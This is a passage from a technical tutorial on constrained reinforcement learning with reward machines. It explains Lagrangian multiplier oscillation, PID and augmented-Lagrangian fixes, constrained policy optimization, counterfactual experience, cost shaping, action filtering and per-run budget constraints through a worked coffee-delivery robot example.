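where λ∗ and π∗ are the optimal price and policy. With the long route as π†, the limit is 0.0684/0.4 = 0.171, which happens to be the exact price. If the safest policy had a cost of 0.39 and the same return, the limit would be 6.84. A finite CMDP has no gap even without Slater's condition, because linear programs have none, but then this limit on the price is missing. If no policy meets the budget at all, a learner that raises λ after every violation keeps raising it forever, which is a useful warning sign.

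The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can only approximate them. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network's action probabilities in each state differ from the ideal ones by at most ε in total, the two normalised occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1, while the occupancy measures of any two policies can differ by at most 2. The error therefore disappears as the network improves, but the bound gives little information about a network of a given quality.

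In practice the learner alternates three steps:

1. It updates Q_r and Q_c for the current policy.
2. It shifts the policy towards actions with a higher Q_r − λQ_c. *SGPC* uses the negative of this expression as the loss for its policy network.
3. It estimates the expected cost C of a whole run and sets λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η is a step size.

### Why the price can cycle

Suppose the coffee agent starts with λ = 0 and η = 0.1, and finds the best policy for the current λ before each update to λ. The update raises λ by 0.06 if that policy takes the short route (C = 1) and lowers it by 0.04 if the policy takes the long route (C = 0).

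| Update | λ | Best policy | Cost C | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | short | 1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.06 | short | 1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.12 | short | 1 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.18 | long | 0 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.14 | short | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.20 | long | 0 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.16 | short | 1 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.22 | long | 0 | 0.18 |

After the eighth update, λ is back at 0.18, and updates 4 to 8 repeat forever. The cycle contains two short-route policies and three long-route ones. Their average cost is 2/5 = 0.4 and their average return is (2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.729)/5 = 0.7974, so the agent behaves optimally on average. But if the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, that policy either crosses every time or never crosses.

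Reducing the step size to η = 0.01 keeps λ within 0.01 of 0.171 once it gets there, but the policy still switches between always and never taking the short route. The agent also takes the short route for the first 29 updates instead of the first three. Even setting λ to exactly 0.171 wouldn't determine which mixture of the two routes to use, because all mixtures have the same penalized return at that value.

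*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves between a central region and two outer ones, and can only get from one outer region to the other through the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal, but no fixed weights on the three regions reliably produce this behaviour. If a step in an outer region is worth less than one in the centre, the agent can do as well as possible by commuting between the centre and one outer region, without ever visiting the other. If it is worth more, the agent does best by staying in one outer region forever. If all three regions are worth the same, every policy earns the same reward.

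### Getting a usable policy

The simplest remedy is to keep the policies from the cycle and draw one at random at the start of each run. The agent must follow that policy until the run ends, because switching halfway would change the cost. In a small problem, the designer can instead average the policies' occupancy measures and divide by each state's total, which gives one policy with a crossing probability of 0.4. Averaging neural network weights has no such justification, so the designer must store several networks.

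The average should exclude the start of training or cover many updates. Each update adds 0.1 times the current policy's excess cost to λ, and λ never hits its floor of 0 in this example, so the average excess after K updates equals λ/(0.1K). After eight updates it is 0.225. Since λ never exceeds 0.22, the average excess is at most 0.01 from the 220th update on.

Another remedy is to damp the changes in λ. PID control, a standard method from engineering that thermostats and cruise control use, reacts to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the update, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced in 2020, as

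λ_{k+1} = max(0, K_P ξ_k + K_I I_k + K_D ∂_k)

Here ξ_k is the latest excess cost C − d, I_k is the running sum of excesses, which cannot fall below 0, and ∂_k is the latest rise in cost, or 0 if the cost fell. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the ordinary update. The K_P and K_D terms raise the Lagrange multiplier as soon as the cost jumps, before the sum grows.

PID control addresses a cause of oscillation that the coffee table leaves out. A neural network's behaviour changes gradually, and λ lags behind it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this delay makes penalties too weak and then too strong, so that the agent alternates between violations and excessive caution. PID control can reduce this oscillation by making λ react faster. It cannot stop the coffee agent's cycle as long as the agent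 jumps to the best policy for each λ, because C is then always 0 or 1, never 0.4, and the sum keeps moving.

Regularisation does stop it, by changing the problem so that each λ has a single best policy and a small change in λ changes that policy only slightly. One way is to reward the agent for keeping its choices random. With a bonus of τ times the entropy of the choice on the coffee square, the best crossing probability is

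q = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.171 − λ)/τ)

With τ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, successive policies cross in 97%, 91%, 78%, 62%, 51% and 46% of runs and then approach 40%, while λ settles at about 0.191. Every policy along the way is over budget. In larger problems, the bonus also makes the agent take some pointless actions. Spoor and colleagues cite 2023 work by Ding and colleagues that uses a regularised Lagrangian to make the last policy converge, so the designer doesn't need to average the policies.

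The augmented Lagrangian has a similar effect, because it adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. For the coffee agent, the learner can maximise 0.729 + 0.171q − ½ max(0, λ + q − 0.4)² and then set λ to max(0, λ + q − 0.4). With λ = 0, the first policy crosses with probability 0.571. λ then becomes 0.171, and the second policy crosses with probability 0.4. Real problems are less tidy because the learner has to estimate the cost and cannot find the exact best policy each time. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) uses an augmented Lagrangian because the multipliers in ordinary off-policy methods often oscillate, and the learner often keeps returning to policies with high reward and high risk. Its method met the safety limits on all the tasks tested.

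Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make λ part of the state. During training, the learner samples many values of λ and trains one policy π(s, λ) that is optimal for each of them. After training, the agent starts with λ = 0 and keeps updating it from the costs it incurs, so λ tracks how far recent costs have exceeded the budget. A coffee robot that updates λ after every delivery would go through the cycle in the table by design, crossing the carpet in two of every five deliveries.

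They prove that, in the long run, the average cost stays within the budget with probability one, and the average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest possible gap between a step's cost and the budget. If each delivery counts as one step, B is 0.6 and the loss is at most 0.018, though the actual loss in the cycle is 0. The theorem covers undiscounted long-run averages and requires that some policy exist that stays strictly within the budget. The method also needs accurate costs after training, so for a CMDPRM the event detectors and the machine must keep running as long as the robot works.

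### Constrained policy optimization

In 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues presented *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) as the first general method for training neural-network policies that comes close to meeting the constraints at every update. Primal-dual methods, which adjust λ alongside the policy, guarantee this only at the end of training. CPO recomputes its multipliers at each update, so it doesn't rely on outdated values.

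Each update solves a local problem:

maximise E[A_r(s, a)]

subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and an average KL divergence between π and π_k of at most δ

The advantage A_r(s, a) is how much more return action a brings in state s than the current policy π_k does on average, and A_c(s, a) is the same for cost. The expectations use the states that π_k visits and the actions of the new policy π, so data from the current policy are enough to estimate them. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. The policies within δ of the current one form the trust region, where these estimates should be reasonably accurate.

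For large networks, CPO replaces the return and cost with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. It then shortens the step if the resulting policy breaks a constraint when checked on the sampled data. If the current policy is so far over budget that no policy in the trust region would meet the constraint, CPO ignores reward and takes a step to lower cost.

The coffee agent would not cycle under CPO. Suppose it crosses with probability 0.3, and δ = 0.01 applies only to the coffee square. The next policy can cross with probability at most 0.37, and the one after that reaches 0.4, the highest probability the cost constraint allows.

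The paper's worst-case bound on the cost of the new policy is

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_c / (1 − γ)²

where ε_c is the largest change in expected cost advantage, in any state, from using the new policy's actions. In the experiments, γ was 0.995 and δ was 0.01. The table shows what the bound then permits, and compares it with the highest cost that any policy could have if each step costs at most 1:

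| γ | δ | Permitted excess | Excess if ε_c = 0.1 | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 12.7 ε_c | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1,400 ε_c | 140 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 0.01 | 5,629 ε_c | 563 | 200 |

With the experiments' settings and a modest ε_c of 0.1, the bound permits more cost than any policy could incur. To lower the permitted excess to 1, δ would have to be about 300,000 times smaller. One task had a budget of 0.1, and keeping the excess below that would require an ε_c under 0.00002. Even in the coffee example, where the step from 0.3 to 0.37 has an ε_c of about 0.07 and the true cost stays below 0.4, the bound permits a cost of about 1.2. The paper says that an update with a full guarantee would take steps too small to be practical. Kushwaha and colleagues overstate the bound when they write that it keeps training safe.

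The case for CPO therefore depends on its experiments. Simulated robots either ran in circles, as on Ant-Circle, or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost straight to the limit on every task, while a primal-dual method with the same kind of trust-region step often overshot or undershot it. On Ant-Circle, the primal-dual agent stayed near the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. The λ needed to enforce the limit then rose faster than the method could raise λ, and the cost spiked. Starting with a very high λ kept the simplest robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

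Two details weaken the comparison. In most tasks, the algorithms limited a more cautious cost that included a learned prediction of future danger, and the main results report that cost, not the original. Achiam and colleagues also tried only two step sizes for λ and did not try PID control of λ, which came later.

### What recent comparisons found

Spoor and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test of ways to set λ. They used eight simulated robot tasks with two cost limits each and trained every method ten times for 35 million steps. All methods used PPO. The fixed multiplier came from a sweep of 25 values between 0.1 and 10. The table counts, over the 16 combinations of task and limit, how often a method's average cost was within the limit at the end of training, and how often it had the highest return among the methods that managed this:

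| Method | Within the limit | Highest return within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ, chosen for the limit | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Ordinary λ update | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID update | 9 of 16 | 6 |

In the remaining case, a navigation task with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit. Some of the misses were small, such as a cost of 25.5 in this case, but others were large. On the same task with a limit of 10, the PID update had a cost of 27.5 and a return of 22.3, while the ordinary update had a cost of 9.1 and a return of 6.6. The PID update used a single setting with no derivative term, so better tuning might help.

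The best method often changed with the budget, even within one task. Spoor and colleagues relate this to the curve of best return against budget, which in some tasks is steep for small budgets and almost flat for larger ones. They recommend testing every method at several budgets. Results also varied widely between training runs. On one running task with a budget of 25, the PID update had an average cost of 16.8 with a standard deviation of 28.3, so a particular trained agent may exceed the budget even when the average is below it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter budget than the one they need. That seems sensible for a CMDPRM, as does measuring the final policy's cost separately afterwards.

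Zhang and colleagues compared multiplier methods built on soft actor-critic, again on eight tasks, with five training runs each. An ordinary λ oscillated strongly. PID control and an existing augmented Lagrangian method reduced the oscillation but often lowered return. Their method, which learns a separate multiplier for each state and adds a quadratic penalty, had the best overall balance of return and cost. But it is designed to keep every state safe, which is stricter than keeping average cost within a budget, and this goal may have put the methods designed for averages at a disadvantage.

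More elaborate control of λ can bring large improvements. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It treats the ordinary and PID updates as special cases of this controller. It reports reductions of up to 74% in the number of violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost, though typical improvements are smaller.

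These figures don't show whether a trust region works better than a multiplier, because Spoor and colleagues compared only multiplier methods and the soft actor-critic comparison left out CPO. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes soft actor-critic with a multiplier as needing less experience than CPO but lacking formal safety guarantees. CPO's guarantee is so loose that losing it matters little. Researchers still build on CPO's local problem, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

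For a CMDPRM, a more practical reason to choose one method over the other is the kind of data each can use. An off-policy learner with a multiplier can add counterfactual experience, but CPO can't simply do so because it estimates its step from runs of the current policy.

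## Using the machine's structure to learn from less experience

An agent can learn how its environment responds only by acting in it. But the designer wrote the reward machine, so software can compute the machine's output for any machine state and any set of events. A learner can therefore get several training examples from each real step and predict some violations before the agent commits them.

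### Counterfactual experience

Toro Icarte and colleagues call their method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After a real transition from s to s′ under action a, the learner works out the events σ = L(s, a, s′). It then steps the machine from every ordinary state ū, not just the one the machine is in, and stores one experience for each. Their version stores only a reward. For a CMDPRM, each experience also needs a cost:

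{ ⟨s, ū, a, δ_r(ū, σ), δ_c(ū, σ), s′, δ_u(ū, σ)⟩ for every ū in U }

Suppose the coffee agent begins its first run by stepping down onto the carpet and then right into the office. It has no coffee, so both steps have a reward and a cost of 0. The learner nevertheless stores four experiences:

| Real step | Machine state | (reward, cost) | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down onto the carpet | u₀ (real) | (0, 0) | u₀ |
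| Down onto the carpet | u₁ (counterfactual) | (0, 1) | u₁ |
| Right into the office | u₀ (real) | (0, 0) | u₀ |
| Right into the office | u₁ (counterfactual) | (1, 0) | end |

The agent learns from the second row that stepping down onto the carpet with coffee has a cost of 1, even though it has never carried coffee. It learns from the fourth row how to finish a delivery. Without CRM, it would have to break the rule at least once to discover the cost.

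An agent that keeps its estimates in a table still has to commit some violations to learn their cost. It always has coffee when it stands on the coffee square, so no earlier visit without coffee can provide an experience of moving right from there. The agent learns the cost of that move only by making it. A neural network might infer the cost from the other step onto the carpet.

CRM is sound because the machine reads events but doesn't affect the environment. The probability p(s′ | s, a) doesn't depend on the machine state u, so the square the agent reached is a fair sample of where it would have gone from any machine state. Each counterfactual experience therefore follows the product's transition probabilities, and the standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies unchanged. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy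 under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. The same reasoning should cover learning Q_r and Q_c for a fixed policy, but not when the policy and a multiplier λ change together.

The argument fails if the machine state represents something physical that s omits. If a robot slips more often when carrying a full cup and s doesn't record the cup, steps without the cup are a biased sample of steps with it. Adding the cup to s removes the bias but also most of the benefit, because steps without the cup then provide no experience of the states with it.

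CRM grew out of Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which the same researchers proposed in 2018. QRM keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state and updates all of them after every transition. The two methods are identical when Q-values are stored in tables. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains one network that takes the machine state as an input. QRM would need 2,048 networks for a CMDPRM with 1,024 machine states, half of them for cost, so CRM is more practical.

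### Counterfactual data and the budget

A counterfactual experience shows what would follow from a pair of environment state and machine state, but not how often the agent reaches that pair, which also affects the expected cost.

Suppose the agent crosses the carpet to fetch its coffee, which incurs no cost while it isn't carrying coffee, and then takes the long route to the office. The run takes six steps and incurs no cost, but CRM stores twelve experiences, including a carpet step from u₁ with a cost of 1. A learner that added up the stored costs would conclude that every run costs 1 and would raise λ, although the agent never breaks the rule. Averaging the stored costs can also underestimate the cost per step. An agent that fetches coffee by the top row and then takes the short route incurs a cost of 1 in four steps, or 0.25 per step, but the average over the eight stored experiences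 is only 0.125.

The learner should therefore train Q_r and Q_c on all the experiences but measure the cost for the λ update only on real episodes. Other quantities that depend on how often the agent visits a state should also be measured only on real experience. For example, Li and colleagues control how boldly their agent explores by comparing the average cost of recent transitions with the limit, and counterfactual transitions would distort that average.

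Most methods for keeping a policy within a budget can't use CRM directly because they are on-policy, and CRM changes the mix of data that an on-policy learner depends on. According to Li and colleagues, on-policy learning is preferred because the learner updates the same policy that gathers the data, so it can enforce the constraint at each update through adjusted gradients or a trust region.

A designer who uses CRM must therefore accept the weaknesses of off-policy learning. Wu and colleagues trace its constraint violations to underestimated cost, as described earlier, and Li and colleagues note that off-policy methods struggled to meet cost limits in OmniSafe, a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. CRM might reduce these violations, since it adds more examples of costly steps to the data, but none of the experiments below tests this because none combines CRM with a cost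 budget.

### How much CRM speeds up learning

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM with the same learning algorithms running on the product MDP without it.

- **Office grid.** The agent alternated between four tasks, such as delivering coffee without breaking decorations. Over 60 runs, CRM learned to solve all four optimally and did so much faster than plain Q-learning. The advantage was smaller when the agent had only the hardest task to learn, since a step taken for one task can also provide experience for the others.
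- **Minecraft-like world.** The agent had ten tasks, such as getting iron and wood in either order and then using a factory. Rewards were so rare that plain Q-learning was hopeless, while CRM learned good policies.
- **Water world.** The agent had to touch moving balls in a given order of colours. This environment has continuous states, so the learners used deep Q-networks. CRM again found the best policies.
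- **Simulated cheetah.** A two-legged running robot had to shuttle between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. CRM averaged about nine laps by the end of training. The same algorithm without CRM did no better than a random policy, even after 30 million steps.

CRM was of little use in a second cheetah task, where the robot had to pass a series of points in one direction and earned its reward at the last one. A robot still near the start can't reach the last point by accident, so its steps contain no counterfactual reward. CRM reached the goal in only some runs. The same problem can arise with costs, because if a forbidden zone lies behind a door that opens only after the machine has changed state, early exploration provides no information about the zone. In later robot experiments, Manganaris and colleagues found that CRM failed on almost every navigation task.

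CRM needs fewer real steps but more computation, because it makes one update per machine state at each step. In the office grid, it raised the average training time from 2.5 to 11.9 seconds for one task, and from 2.9 to 32.1 seconds for four. In the water world with ten tasks, training took 23.4 hours instead of 3.1. Part of CRM's advantage per real step may come from these extra updates, since the plain learners made only one update per step or used smaller batches. On the cheetah task, however, the failure after 30 million steps suggests that more training alone wouldn't have closed the gap.

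Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested a hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each edge of the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It usually learned faster than CRM at first but ended up with worse policies, because each sub-policy learns only to reach the next machine state as fast as possible, regardless of what comes after. On the shuttling task, the cheetah reached each point at full speed and overshot it, completing about six laps. Azpur's plan to learn a sub-policy for each part of the task could have the same problem. A budget makes the problem harder because the sub-policies would have to share a single limit on the whole run.

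### Learning every trade-off at once

Aronis and colleagues extended CRM to machines that output a list of rewards, so each counterfactual experience carries the whole list. They added it to Pareto Q-learning, an algorithm for small problems that doesn't weigh the objectives against each other in advance. For each state and action, Pareto Q-learning keeps a set of value lists and drops any list if another is at least as good on every objective and better on one. The remaining lists represent the trade-offs that form the Pareto front.

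They tested it on their two-button grid, with the sequences A, B, B and B, A, A as the two objectives. The learners had 50,000 steps in each of 30 runs. A planning algorithm with full knowledge of the environment supplied the correct front for comparison.

| What the agent can do | Plain Pareto Q-learning | With CRM |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat B, A, A; completing A, B, B ends the run | finds the whole front | finds it sooner and more steadily |
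| Repeat B, A, A; complete A, B, B once and carry on | finds only a couple of points | finds the whole front |
| Repeat both sequences | misses the extremes and the exact centre | finds the whole front |

In the second task, the plain learner soon found the policy that completes A, B, B first. Its estimates for the alternatives, which complete B, A, A a few more times beforehand, always lagged behind, so those policies looked worse than they were and the algorithm dropped them. CRM avoided this by updating all the machine states evenly.

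Finding the right values didn't always produce the best policies in practice. In the third task, the learned policies ran in episodes of 200 steps, too short for many of CRM's policies to reach their intended trade-offs. The plain learner ended with a higher hypervolume, which measures how large a range of outcomes the policies match or beat. CRM had the higher average score across 50 weightings of the two objectives. CRM took 1.6 to 4.6 times as long to run, although the machines had at most ten states.

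The experiments had no costs or budgets, but the method could handle a CMDPRM if the designer treated negative cost as a second reward. The coffee agent's front consists of the short and long routes. A designer who knows the front can meet any budget by choosing randomly between neighbouring policies at the start of each run, so no learner has to adjust λ. However, the algorithm stores a set of values for every state and action, so it suits only small problems.

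### Making rare costs denser

*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports the earliest close experimental test of a machine-generated cost. The cost depends on the state of a finite automaton, and the learner also receives that state as an input. The paper is a revised version of the formal-language paper that appeared earlier as a forerunner of the CMDPRM.

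Usually only the violating states of the automaton have a cost, so the agent gets no warning until it has broken the rule. Quint and colleagues therefore add a term that depends on how close the automaton is to a violation:

c̃(u, u′) = c(u′) + β (γ Φ(u′) − Φ(u))

Φ(u) = (1/2)^(E[t_v(u)] / t_base)

Here t_v(u) is the average number of steps from automaton state u to the next violation, measured over runs of the current policy. The constant t_base is the episode length divided by the cost limit, and β sets the strength of the extra term. With 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, t_base is 40. A state that averages 40 steps to a violation then has Φ = 0.5, and one that averages 80 has Φ = 0.25. The extra term raises the agent's cost when it moves closer to a violation and lowers it when it moves away.

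Toro Icarte and colleagues use a similar term for rewards but compute Φ from the machine alone, by finding the best return the agent could get if it could choose the events. This wouldn't work for costs, because an agent that could choose the events would choose harmless ones, and every state from which it could still avoid a violation would look equally safe. Quint and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating Φ from real runs.

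The extra term should leave the ranking of policies unchanged because it cancels over a run. When the learner adds up the discounted terms of a run with T steps, each intermediate Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

Σ_t γ^t β (γ Φ(u_{t+1}) − Φ(u_t)) = β (γ^T Φ(u_T) − Φ(u₀))

If Φ is 0 in end states, or the run never ends and γ is below 1, only −βΦ(u₀) remains. Every run starts in u₀, so every policy's expected cost falls by the same amount.

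For the coffee agent, let γ = 0.9, β = 1, Φ(u₀) = 0.3, Φ(u₁) = 0.6 and Φ(end) = 0. The short route then has these costs:

| Step | Machine state | Original cost | Extra term | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | u₀ → u₀ | 0 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Down, onto the coffee square | u₀ → u₁ | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Right, onto the carpet | u₁ → u₁ | 1 | −0.06 | 0.94 |
| Right, into the office | u₁ → end | 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

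The agent now loses 0.24 when it picks up the coffee and regains that amount on delivery. The discounted extra terms add up to −0.3 on both routes. The short route's total falls from 0.81 to 0.51 and the long route's from 0 to −0.3, so the difference is still 0.81.

The ranking stays the same, but the new cost can't be compared directly with the original budget. Allowing crossings in 40% of runs corresponds to a budget of 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.324 from the start of the run. If the learner compared the new cost with this figure, the agent could cross in 77% of runs. The learner must either lower the budget by βΦ(u₀) or measure the original cost. If the budget limits an undiscounted sum, only measuring the original cost is safe, because the extra terms no longer cancel when γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, β = 1 and Φ staying at 0.5 for 1,000 steps, these terms would lower the measured cost by about 5,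 so an agent could gain by staying near danger.

Φ must also have the same value in all end states, so a designer can't assign a higher value to those that represent failure. In the reward version of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent gets a bonus of 0.9 or 1 on the step where it breaks a decoration and ends the run. The rest of the run cancels out this bonus, but the bonus could still mislead a learner early in training. A CMDPRM that lets the run continue after a violation doesn't have this problem.

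### Results in Safety Gym

Quint and colleagues tested the automaton state as an additional input in twelve Safety Gym environments, using PPO with an adjustable λ and a cost limit of 25. They compared it with the same algorithm without the automaton state. The table gives four of the results, averaged over the last 25 episodes of training, as fractions of what PPO achieved with no constraint:

| Environment | Return with automaton state | Return without | Violations with automaton state | Violations without |
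|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal1 | 0.750 | 0.918 | 0.427 | 0.925 |
| Point-Push2 | 0.938 | 0.670 | 0.173 | 0.295 |
| Car-Push2 | 0.256 | 0.025 | 0.086 | 0.115 |
| Car-Button2 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.147 | 0.009 |

The paper reports that using the automaton state improved both return and cost in six environments. Its figures support this count if cost means the total over all of training, which was lower with the automaton state in eleven environments. If cost instead means violations at the end of training, both measures improved in only four. On Point-Goal1, using the automaton state more than halved these violations but lowered the return. On Car-Button2, it led to about sixteen times as many violations, with a return still close to zero. It was not worse on both measures in any environment.

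The figures are fractions, so they don't show which agents met the limit of 25. The tests also provide little evidence about history-dependent rules, because the automaton tracked the distance to the nearest hazard, in ten bands, and the robot's sensors already measured that distance. The improvement probably came from presenting the distance in a convenient form.

The extra cost term had a more limited effect. It improved return at a given cost only when the penalty on cost was small, so the agent earned high returns and often violated constraints.

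In a test on the simulated cheetah, the automaton had to remember recent movements because the rule forbade each joint from switching back and forth between two directions twice in a row. With a moderate fixed penalty, the automaton state and the extra cost term, violations fell from 83 to 62 per episode, and the reward rose from 1,555 to 2,524. A much larger penalty cut violations to 17 but also reduced the reward to 639. The baseline agent had no constraint, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the automaton state contributed.

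### Filtering actions one step ahead

If the limit on violations is zero, the agent can use the automaton to block actions. Before acting, it advances a copy of the automaton using the event that its preferred action would cause. If the copy enters a violating state, the agent tries its next-best action, and so on until it finds a permitted one.

Quint and colleagues tested this on Atari games with a deep Q-network, which conveniently ranks all the actions. One rule forbade moving in the same direction four times in a row, and another forbade dithering. A third, for Breakout, required the paddle to follow the ball. The table shows the average score and, in brackets, the number of violations per 100 steps:

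| Game and rule | No constraint | Filter in training and testing | Filter in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, repeated moves | 272 (13.59) | 302 (0) | 320 (0.09) |
| Breakout, following the ball | 272 (13.40) | 218 (0) | 282 (0.11) |
| Seaquest, dithering | 2,250 (1.61) | 2,285 (0) | 2,256 (0.01) |
| Space Invaders, repeated moves | 605 (10.88) | 587 (0) | 583 (14.62) |

With the filter on during testing, the agents never broke a rule, and their scores usually suffered little. The rule about following the ball lowered scores more, and the researchers concluded that they had made it too strict. When tested without the filter, the Breakout agents mostly obeyed the rules, but the Space Invaders agent broke its rule more often than an agent that had never had a constraint. The filter may have replaced the agent's forbidden actions without teaching it to avoid them. An agent trained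 with a filter should therefore keep using it after training.

The method requires knowing what event an action will cause. That was easy here because the rules concerned the agent's own moves and what was already on the screen. It would be harder for a coffee robot on a slippery floor, which can't be sure whether its next step will end on the carpet.

It also assumes that a permitted action always exists. This was true of every rule in the Atari tests, but Quint and colleagues acknowledge that other rules might require looking further ahead. Suppose a robot carrying coffee needs two squares to stop. Two squares from the carpet, the filter lets it keep going, because the next square is bare floor. One square from the carpet, every action takes the robot onto it, so the filter has no safe action to allow. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, make the same point about states that don't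 count as unsafe but make a later violation unavoidable. They therefore train a second policy only to stay safe, and let it take over when the risk becomes too high.

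## Constraints that must hold on every run

With a budget of 0.4, the coffee agent's best policy crosses the carpet in 40% of runs. That may be acceptable for a carpet, but some costs need a stricter limit. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of landing a plane, where a 99% success rate may not be enough. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) points out that a car stops when it runs out of fuel, even if its expected fuel use is within the limit.

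A limit on average cost can also hide large differences between starting positions. Sootla and colleagues trained CPO and a Lagrangian method to balance a double pendulum. Both met the limit on average, but they kept cost low only from some starting positions and did not control it from others.

In theory, a budget of exactly 0 makes a constraint on average cost hold on every run. If no cost is negative, the average can be 0 only if the agent incurs a cost with probability 0. But no policy can stay strictly below a budget of 0, so Slater's condition fails and the multiplier λ may have to grow without limit. A zero budget also doesn't suit fuel, since every trip uses some. Researchers have therefore tried including the remaining budget in the state, or limiting the largest cost at any single step of a run instead of the total.

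### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

McMahan and Zhu call a constraint "anytime" if the running total of cost never exceeds the budget in any run:

Pr(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_t ≤ B for every t) = 1

B limits the total cost of each run, whereas d limits the average across runs. If costs are never negative, it is enough to check the total at the end of the run. If refuelling counts as a negative cost, the total so far must stay within B at every step, because a car that runs out of fuel on the road can't reach the next station.

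For the coffee agent, any B below 1 rules out crossing the carpet, and B = 1 allows one crossing in every run. The best return therefore jumps from 0.729 to 0.9 at B = 1, whereas with a budget on the average cost it rises steadily with d. McMahan and Zhu prove that such jumps can occur in general, so the linear program that solves the average-cost problem no longer works. They also prove that the agent never needs to randomise.

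When a constraint must hold on every run, the robot needs to track its costs. Suppose it makes several deliveries in one run with B = 1. If its policy depends only on its position and the machine state, it must either avoid the carpet on every delivery or risk crossing it twice. A robot that tracks its running total can cross once and then take the long route.

Sootla and colleagues give the agent this information as an extra input z, the remaining budget:

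z₀ = B

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ

The division by γ accounts for discounting, because a later cost counts for less and the same budget covers more of it. It also makes the update the same at every step, so the learner doesn't need to know the time. With B = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the clumsy route that steps onto the carpet twice exceeds the budget on its third step:

| Step after pick-up | Budget before | Cost | Budget after |
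|---|---|---|---|
| Right, onto the carpet | 1.5 | 1 | 0.556 |
| Up | 0.556 | 0 | 0.617 |
| Down, onto the carpet | 0.617 | 1 | −0.425 |

The learner then replaces the reward with a penalty of −n on every step where z is negative. If n were infinite, any policy with a finite expected return would stay within the budget with probability one, and the best such policy would solve the every-run problem. In practice n must be finite, and Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite case as n grows. But rare violations can still be worthwhile under a finite penalty. If a shortcut adds 0.1 to the return and breaks the limit in one run in 1,000, the agent avoids it only if a violation lowers that run's return by more than 100.

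In practice n can't be very large either. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but more runs went over budget at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary cost of a step was between 0 and 1.

The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm because it changes only the environment. On a pendulum swing-up task, Sootla and colleagues added it to PPO, soft actor-critic and TRPO, the trust-region method that CPO extends. All three stayed within budget in every test run, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions exceeded it in some. In Safety Gym, a few runs still exceeded the budget. The tests used 100 runs for each of five trained policies. These 500 runs are too few to establish safety with probability one, because a method that exceeds the budget in 0.6% of runs has about a 5% chance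 of passing them all.

Another experiment on the double pendulum removed z from the policy's inputs but kept the penalty. The agent then left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task, presumably because its actions could no longer depend on how much budget remained. Using z as an input also lets the designer change B without retraining. A policy trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than a policy trained only with a budget of 60.

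Sauté RL doesn't prevent violations during training. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a related method, Simmer, which varies the budget during training and made exploration safer in experiments. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) avoids exploration by learning from stored data. It uses the same division by γ and identifies the states in which the agent can still stay safe with a given remaining budget.

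### How many states the budget adds

McMahan and Zhu add the exact total cost so far to the state. Their algorithm begins with the starting state and a total of 0. From each pair of state and total, it allows only actions that cannot push the total above B, and adds the pairs these actions can reach. An ordinary planning or learning algorithm can then solve the enlarged problem. An allowed action may lead to a pair where no action is allowed, but planning detects and avoids these dead ends. If every state has a zero-cost action, there are no dead ends.

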